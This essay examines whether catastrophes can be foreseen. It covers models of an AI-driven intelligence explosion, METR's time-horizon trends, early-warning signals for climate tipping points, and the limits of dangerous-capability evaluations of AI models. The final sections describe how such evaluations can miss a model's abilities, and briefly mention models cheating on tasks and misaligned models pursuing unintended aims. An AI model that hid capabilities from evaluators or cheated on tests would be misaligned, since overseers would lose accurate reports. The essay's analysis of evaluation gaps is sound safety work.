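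The threshold for nuclear weapons is the critical mass. A chain reaction dies out in a lump of uranium slightly below that mass and grows exponentially in one slightly above it.

Long tasks have a more gradual kind of threshold, because small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, somebody who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). At 99% per step the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. The chance of success is higher in real plans, because people and AI systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

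### Research that speeds itself up

A constant doubling time is not the fastest possibility. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* analyses this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.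 If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate from a given effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E = cA, where c depends on the computing power available. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k · A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1 and k = θ · c^λ.

Each doubling of A now has two opposite effects. The additional researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ/β is greater than 1, the first effect is stronger and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 2. According to the equation, A becomes infinite on a definite date. If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential with a constant doubling time.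 If λ/β is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The outcome therefore depends on this ratio, which researchers call r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety strategy of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data. The standard error is 0.15, so the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. Estimates for several other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but those differences are not significant either.

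*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data are poor. For instance, they measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is a weak guide to how much work those people did.

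*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, works out what these estimates would imply. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. Software progress currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. From there, the next doublings take 3.4 months, then 2.6, then 2.0. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

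If the same calculation continues, A becomes infinite in about month 19, only two months after the tenfold acceleration. That is impossible, so the equation must fail at some earlier point, but we can't tell from the equation when. The value of λ also seems too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2.6, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. However, setting λ to 1 and leaving the ratio unchanged only delays the tenfold acceleration from month 17 to about month 23.

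An error in the ratio, r, would matter much more. Computing power and software improved together in the past, so some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have come from bigger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data and from a few changes that pay off mainly at large scale. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, which would make r higher. Chan and colleagues add that the loop could not take off at all if experiments need more and more computing power as the leading models grow, but nobody has enough data to say whether they do.

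The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Long training runs now take three months or more. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and A never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, which Ord regards as the default result when the model includes separate cycles.

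A minimum generation time is only mildly reassuring for people who need time to prepare, because it limits the number of steps but not their size. If progress per generation keeps growing, the gap in ability between successive releases will widen, and Ord warns that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the chance that a feedback loop of this sort would produce more than three years of AI progress in under one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. The paper presents these figures as guesses. At a pace of tenfold a year, even three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase.

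### Smooth progress and the calendar

Google DeepMind's safety strategy relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues call this approximate continuity. If it holds, developers can extrapolate from present systems and prepare for the next few steps without guarding against every conceivable ability at once.

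The strategy can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. If surprises are too frequent, the company would not have the resources to deal with them. A surprise limited to one ability is more tolerable because a model that suddenly becomes excellent at one thing will usually still lack other abilities it would need to do serious damage.

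This rests partly on AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. Shah and colleagues also argue that when thousands of researchers work on many separate problems, a breakthrough on one seldom moves the whole field much. The economist Robin Hanson similarly holds that innovation rarely comes in large steps. In one study Shah and colleagues cite, researchers could predict the overall scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power to within 20 percentage points. This is only moderately helpful, since a model predicted to score 50% could score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

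In 2022 and 2023, researchers disputed whether AI had already broken the rule. Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models, present in large ones and impossible to predict by extrapolation. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most cases came from how the models were scored. If an answer earns nothing until every part of it is right, steady improvement looks like a sudden leap, for the same reason as in the 100-step plan. Shah and colleagues mostly side with Schaeffer and found only a few cases of a model going from chance to over 90% in one step. But they concede that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, and that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the leap.

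The assumption of approximate continuity concerns progress relative to research effort, not calendar time. Shah and colleagues accept that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research, there is a significant chance of a large jump as measured in months or years. The assumption would still hold, because research effort would have jumped as well. They propose that AI systems also do much of the safety research, so that it speeds up at the same rate. This is partly why they are willing to defer work on some of the more speculative risks.

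This could work for defences that consist of research or software, but it is much less convincing for those that need laws, treaties or factories. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. Such a defence takes calendar time to put in place, however smooth progress looks when plotted against research effort.

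### AI progress in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. It tracks models' time horizons, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour and was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

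Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, that would have taken 33 months, but it took 20. By AI Impacts' method, this put AI just over one year ahead of its old trend, well short of the ten years that count as even a moderate discontinuity. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. Even so, it shows that "years of past progress" can be a poor measure of danger when past progress was already fast.

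The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3. At the present rate of growth, however, that would shift the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

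*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection by comparing the trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolations of METR's measure give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon for real work were growing as fast as the one for tests, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Slower growth would give more warning of dangers that depend on long, messy projects, although a few months of data from one company is limited evidence. METR's own results also varied with the kind of task. When it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom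 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the research feedback loop has begun. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate is also about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR thinks that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence of this, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). One doubling of speed does not show that r is above 1, since the gain could level off.

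The sharpest break in any trend was in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the new rate held until November, those nine months brought as much progress as more than five years at the old rate.

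Researchers disagree about the cause. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require a feedback loop. If it is right, the loss should decline more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. People outside the company would still have experienced a sudden change, because a backlog of progress can arrive as abruptly as a breakthrough.

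Two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, showed no break in trend when the loss sped up, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve, Kaplan (2026) notes that the loss also leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

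In mathematics the change was abrupt. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (2022) and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). From OpenAI's chart, gw infers that this model, or a close relative of it, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. An almost complete proof does not count as a solution, so a small improvement in a model can be enough to solve a famous problem. Mathematicians saw a sudden change when OpenAI's loss went from 0.8 to 0.76, and OpenAI published that number only afterwards.

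Pachocki has at least predicted the next threshold, expecting further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range would take five to six months at the rate since February, but about three years at the earlier rate. The amount of warning therefore depends heavily on whether gw is right that the acceleration was a one-time catch-up.

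## Can any measurement warn of a global catastrophe in advance?

Forecasters have good leading indicators for hurricanes, partly because hurricanes come every year and forecasters can check what they got wrong. Global catastrophes are rare, and some kinds have never happened, so an indicator for them is hard to build and even harder to test.

### What a leading indicator needs

Climate scientists have studied this problem in detail because they want to know whether parts of the climate are close to a tipping point, where a small further push causes a large and possibly irreversible change. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, insist that a testable warning has to give a period, such as the next twenty years, because nobody can ever show that a forecast of collapse at some unspecified date was wrong. The warning also has to come early enough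 for people to decide what to do and then do it.

A good indicator misses few events and raises few false alarms, but reducing one usually increases the other. Most indicators are a number with a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more events but also raises more false alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a score that accounts for both. It is the share of events caught plus the share of ordinary periods without an alarm, minus one. An indicator that catches 90% of events and gives no alarm in 95% of ordinary periods scores 0.85, while an alarm that always rings catches every event but scores zero.

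Researchers need past catastrophes to measure how often an indicator misses them. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of them, researchers would have to see it catch 29 in a row (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If the catastrophe happens once in a thousand years on average, that takes about 29,000 years. They could measure the false-alarm rate within a lifetime, since 59 years with neither a catastrophe nor an alarm would show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% a year.

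A warning indicator for an unprecedented event cannot be tested on past cases. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, therefore calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem, unlike predicting earthquakes or market crashes. Researchers can test their methods on simulations, but they then have to assume that the simulations are accurate.

Weaker kinds of warning are still possible. Lenton (2011) counts knowing that an event could occur as one form of early warning, followed by judging that it is becoming more likely and then forecasting when it will happen. Szilard had the first kind in 1933, which led him to propose a scheme for secrecy but did not persuade many other physicists.

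### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even an accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, and an indicator catches 90% of catastrophes but also gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years. Over 100,000 years, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with a catastrophe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
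| Ordinary years | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. People would hear an alarm roughly every twenty years, with about 55 false alarms for each correct one.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a catastrophe that year from 0.1% to 1.8%. Whether people should act on it depends on what the action costs. An action that would entirely prevent the catastrophe is worth taking if the loss it prevents is more than about 56 times its cost. Checking emergency stockpiles would easily pass that test for a global catastrophe, but closing most of the world's factories might not. Du Plessis and colleagues add that a beneficial measure with no drawbacks needs no warning system, since people should take it anyway. Repeated false alarms also make people stop trusting the system.

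A second test makes alarms much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 24% of the alarms that pass both tests will be correct, although the two together catch only 81% of catastrophes. Reliability also depends on the underlying risk. If that risk were 1% a year, the original indicator would be right in 15% of its alarms. People interpreting an alarm therefore need to know how common the catastrophe is, which is disputed for the worst catastrophes.

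### The anthropic shadow

People usually estimate the frequency of natural disasters from the historical and geological record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this record is misleading for the worst disasters, because people can find a catastrophe in their past only if it left somebody alive to look. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could observe.

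Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period and, if it happens, leaves no observers with probability Q. Then survivors will find it in their past with probability

(1 − Q)P / (1 − PQ).

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happens and somebody survives it, and the denominator is the chance that there are any observers at all. If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, the catastrophe strikes 500 of every 1,000 Earths and leaves observers on 50 of them. There are also observers on the 500 Earths it misses, so 50 of the 550 Earths with observers, or about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. The true probability is 50%, 5.5 times as high.

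As Q approaches 1, the probability of finding the catastrophe in the past falls to zero whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everybody. They apply this to a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because more energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for some 4.5 billion years without destroying them. If cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, people would not exist to make this argument.

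The formula is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the conclusion does not follow. Survivors who already know that P is 50% should expect to find a figure of 9%. Someone trying to estimate P does not know its value, and also has the evidence that people have survived, which would be unlikely if such catastrophes were common.

Suppose the death rate is the same, and people look back over eleven periods and find one huge volcanic eruption. The chance of an eruption could be 1 in 2 per period or 1 in 11. Given that they survived all eleven periods, a single eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, because survivors tend to come from worlds that had unusually few eruptions. This effect is called the anthropic shadow. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the two effects favour the lower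 rate, which is the frequency they observed, by about 70 to 1.

One objection is that survivors could only have observed survival. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance and could have observed a catastrophe there. The Martian and the person on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so it would be odd for their estimates to differ. This seems right to the extent that their evidence is the same. Thomas concedes that the full analysis depends on the disputed question of how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

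If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural risks are low. Homo sapiens has existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural extinction risk had been 7 in 100,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million.

New technologies haven't existed long enough for a record without catastrophe to show that their risk is low. The world has gone 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack, but if the risk had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 44% chance of getting this far. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 81 years rule out only a constant risk above about 3.6% a year.

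### What near misses add

Near misses seem to help with the shortage of data. The yearly risk of nuclear war is roughly the number of dangerous crises per year multiplied by the chance that a crisis ends in war. Historians can at least try to count the crises.

Thomas's imaginary observer knows the second number, how deadly eruptions are, but nobody knows how likely a nuclear crisis is to end in war. Suppose there had been 20 serious crises in those 81 years. As none of them led to war, the chance of war per crisis could be anything up to about 14%, by the same 95% standard. Multiplying that by 20 crises in 81 years gives a limit of 3.4% a year, almost the same as the limit from the absence of war alone, so the number of crises by itself adds practically nothing.

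The details of each incident are more useful. The crisis aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 pointed to specific improvements, such as better communications and stricter control over launches, that were worth making whatever the overall probability of war. But people can learn from a near miss only if they recognise it, and the American sailors dropping the depth charges did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear weapon.

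Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago as perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, because it conceivably reduced humanity to around 1,000 people.

### Critical slowing down

Some researchers hope to warn of catastrophes without data from past ones, by using a sign that many kinds of system share. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed work suggesting that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may all show similar statistical signals as they approach a tipping point.

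The best-known signal is critical slowing down. A ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer and longer to return, and eventually a nudge sends it away for good. In the same way, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple equation for this is

dy = −α · y · dt + σ · dW.

Here y is the distance from the normal state, α is the speed of recovery, and σ · dW stands for small random shocks. If researchers measure y at regular intervals of length Δ, each value is on average φ = e^(−αΔ) times the one before, and the variance of y is σ²/2α. α falls to zero at the tipping point, and as it falls, φ rises towards 1 and the variance grows. For example, with monthly measurements, a fall in α from 1 to 0.1 per month raises φ from 0.37 to 0.90 and increases the variance tenfold. Researchers can see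 both changes in the data without knowing what is driving the system.

This has worked in a real ecosystem. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to disrupt its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Scheffer and colleagues, quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), thought people might find the thresholds in systems such as lakes, where they can watch transitions repeatedly.

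According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the signal depends on the system approaching the tipping point slowly and in a consistent direction, on the random shocks being small and fairly simple, and on researchers having plenty of good data. Otherwise, the signal can be absent before a collapse or appear when none is coming. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that even fairly simple ecological models can collapse with no change in the usual indicators. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always give the signals but never tip.

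Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a further problem with testing such indicators on historical collapses. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never got worse, so there was no approaching tipping point, but in 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. When they examined only those runs, many showed the rising variance and correlation that are supposed to warn of a tipping point. A stable population can cross the threshold only through a rapid series of losses, which looks like the slowing down that precedes a tipping point.

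Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that a collapse was still unlikely when the signal appeared, because the population tended strongly to return to its normal size. Many other populations would have had a similar run of losses and recovered. To judge how reliable the signal is, researchers have to look at the populations that recovered too, which they can do in repeated experiments but seldom in history. The European Environment Agency's collection of early warnings had much the same weakness.

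### The dispute over the Atlantic

The most prominent use of these methods is to forecast a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The AMOC partly sustains itself because it carries salt north, and salty water is denser, so it sinks more easily. Enough fresh water from rain and melting ice could dilute the salty water and keep it from sinking.

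*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) predicted that the circulation would tip around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109 if the paper's model is approximately correct. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) uses a newer method based on machine learning and gives a date before mid-century.

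Critics doubt the underlying data. Scientists have measured the strength of the AMOC directly only since 2004, so for earlier decades they rely on "fingerprints", mostly sea surface temperatures south of Greenland. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns et al., 2026) tested the usual fingerprints in five climate models, where the true strength of the simulated current is known, and found that they tracked it poorly. It then developed better fingerprints. When applied to real temperatures, the new fingerprints did not confirm the large recent weakening that the older ones suggest, but they did not rule out a loss of stability either.

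The signals also may not appear in time. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated records that ended in collapse and found that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years beforehand. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* reports no consistent rise in these indicators during various 300-year periods before a collapse in another climate model. It still concludes that the AMOC is on course to tip, based on a different sign derived from the physics of the circulation.

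Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, adds that the AMOC may shut down region by region, in which case it is hard to tell from the signals whether a partial or full collapse is coming. A year later, Lohmann described this kind of difficulty as a catch-22. Critical slowing down is attractive because researchers can use it without a detailed model of the system, but they need such a model to find out what the slowing down will lead to. If the climate changes quickly, the signal may also become detectable only long after the point of no return.

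The forecast dates therefore deserve little confidence. There is better evidence that the AMOC could collapse, since some current climate models produce a collapse within the next two centuries. Knowing only that a collapse is possible is the weakest of Lenton's grades of warning, and governments would have to decide what to do with roughly that much information.

### Do these signals exist for technology?

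The first nuclear reactor is a textbook example. If each neutron in a pile of uranium and graphite leads on average to k new ones, and k is below 1, a single starting neutron produces an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, including itself. That total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutrons also take longer to die away as k approaches 1. As Fermi's team added layers to the Chicago pile in 1942, they measured the growing response and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They could predict this because they approached the threshold slowly, took good measurements and understood the mechanism. Their measurements gave people outside the project no warning of the bomb.

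Most new technologies do not meet these conditions. AI capability, for example, is rising steeply and has no stable state to return to after a small shock, so there is no speed of recovery to measure. Before the Slammer worm's release, there were no infected computers whose numbers could fluctuate. Speed is another difficulty, because the strength of the signals in physical systems depends partly on how fast the transition happens, as Clements and Ozgul (2016) note in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*.

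The method seems more promising when applied to the societies that a technology might damage. If a catastrophe can build up through declining resilience, as Kasirzadeh suggests, it would be useful to record how long hospitals, electricity grids or food supplies take to recover after each disruption. Longer recovery times would be a reason to repair these systems even if nobody knew what the next shock would be. Recovery times would not show how close a society was to collapse, since there are no data from the collapse of a modern global society to compare them with.

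### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem with human adversaries. Before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, there was a good deal of evidence that something was coming. The Hoover Institution lists some of it. On 3 December, Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes and secret documents. On 6 December, the FBI in Honolulu saw members of the Japanese consulate burning papers. Hours before the attack, an American destroyer identified a Japanese submarine.

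In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained the failure to foresee the attack by distinguishing signals, evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand (quoted on a University of North Carolina course page). Earlier false alarms had also made officials less responsive to warnings.

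The same selection problem applies here. The burning papers look like a clear warning today because we know the attack came the next morning. To judge how strong a warning they were on 6 December, a historian would need to know how often consulates burned papers and no attack followed.

Combining several signs can help, provided they are independent. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given week is 0.1%, and an analyst sees four signs, each five times as common before an attack as at other times. If the signs are independent, the chance of an attack rises to 38%. If all four come from one rumour, they count as a single sign, and the chance rises only to 0.5%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more, which leaves less time to respond.

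Wohlstetter's distinction applies only if somebody is looking for the danger. In his foreword to the book, which appears in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling included among the causes of surprise possibilities that nobody thinks of and those that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. More data will not help with either. Schelling also mentioned people's inability to act until they are sure, which is more a problem of response than of measurement.

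### Where warning works

Asteroid impacts are the best example of a global catastrophe that can be foreseen. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers can predict an impact by finding asteroids and calculating their orbits from the law of gravity. They have found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Ćirković and colleagues accept that these searches, which the anthropic shadow does not affect, are now more important than craters for estimating the danger.

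Astronomers can also check an alarm with little effort. In December 2004 they briefly put the chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in 2029 at about 2.7%. Within days, they found the asteroid in older images and ruled out that impact. Small asteroids follow the same physical laws as large ones but hit the Earth more often, so astronomers can use them to test their predictions. In October 2008 they discovered one a few metres wide about twenty hours before it struck, and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over Sudan. Comets are harder to find early, as the comet Siding Spring showed.

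Genetic surveillance for new pathogens also looks for the cause of the harm. Laboratories sequence the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers, and search it for known dangerous sequences or for unfamiliar ones that are quickly becoming more common. They can do this before any patient falls ill, which would help greatly against the slow-acting virus that Bostrom imagined. If infections double every week, finding the virus when one person in 100,000 has it, instead of one in 100, gains about ten weeks. That is enough time to distribute masks and restrict travel, but far too little to develop and manufacture a new vaccine.

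False alarms are a bigger problem for sequencing than for astronomy. Harmless microbes also multiply suddenly, and biologists cannot calculate how deadly a virus will be from its genome the way astronomers calculate an orbit. Biologists do at least get regular practice from ordinary outbreaks, since new strains of influenza spread every year.

In both fields, the cause exists before most of the harm, people can observe it directly, and they know roughly what it will do next. Developers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities also try to observe a cause directly, but they know far less about what it will do. Lovelock's team was in a similar position in 1973, when it measured CFCs accurately but saw no danger in them.

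## Do tests of AI systems give enough warning?

AI companies and outside evaluators test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research. These tests, known as dangerous-capability evaluations, have given useful warning of gradual gains, and companies have added safeguards in response to the results. The tests may give much less warning of a sudden gain.

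### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators first describe a threat, such as a small team using an AI model to design a new pathogen. Since they can't let anyone build a real pathogen, they choose tasks to stand in for the threat and set a threshold at which they would treat the danger as real. Then they try to get the best performance they can from the model, which they call elicitation. If the model fails only because it lacked a suitable tool, they will underestimate what it can do.

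METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff measure a model's time horizon. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, for a total of about 1,000 attempts. Staff check whether it cheated and whether it had enough room to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks, which is short even compared with the 3.6 months that the time horizon now takes to double.

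A model with a middling average score may still be completely reliable at a particular dangerous task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Tests can also make models look more capable than they are in real use. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. This probably explains part of the large gap Naam found between test results and real work inside OpenAI and Google.

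### From a score to a judgement about risk

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

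It reached the same verdict on CB-2 for the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario.

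However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. These faults would make it a poor replacement for an expert, though it could still speed up an expert's work.

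That reasoning is sensible, but it depends on how much weight Anthropic gives to each result. Doing fifteen days' work in two would look alarming by itself. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know how high the number would have to be to change it. Anthropic has acknowledged that these are close calls. It called its CB-2 verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it held the verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

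Mowshowitz also expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the faults that hold these models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". A simple calculation shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose a project succeeds only if the model gets the literature, the calculations and the judgement calls right, and its chances are 90%, 90% and 10%. The project then succeeds 8% of the time. Raising the first two chances to 99% increases this to just 10%, while raising only the third, to 80%, increases it to 65%. Evaluators could therefore see little change in the overall danger while a model improved at what it already did well, and then see an eightfold rise when its judgement improved.

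Developers would probably notice the change when they tested the improved model, so they could still withhold it. But the previous model's scores would have given them little reason to start building a defence that takes longer to prepare, such as a stockpile of vaccines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar point about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

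The biology tests are also slow to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticises Anthropic for depending on tests that need a lot of human labour, and finds that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from 28 May 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks later.

### Abilities that evaluators fail to bring out

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing six attempts in a row (0.9^6), so an evaluator who ran six attempts could easily conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. This matters most in hacking, where software can quickly check whether an attempt worked, whereas in biology each check may take weeks in a laboratory.

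A model can also do more after its release, without further training, as people build better tools for it. The teams that tested Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributed to the product and its tools. Once somebody fixes those, the same model may score higher than it did in the test.

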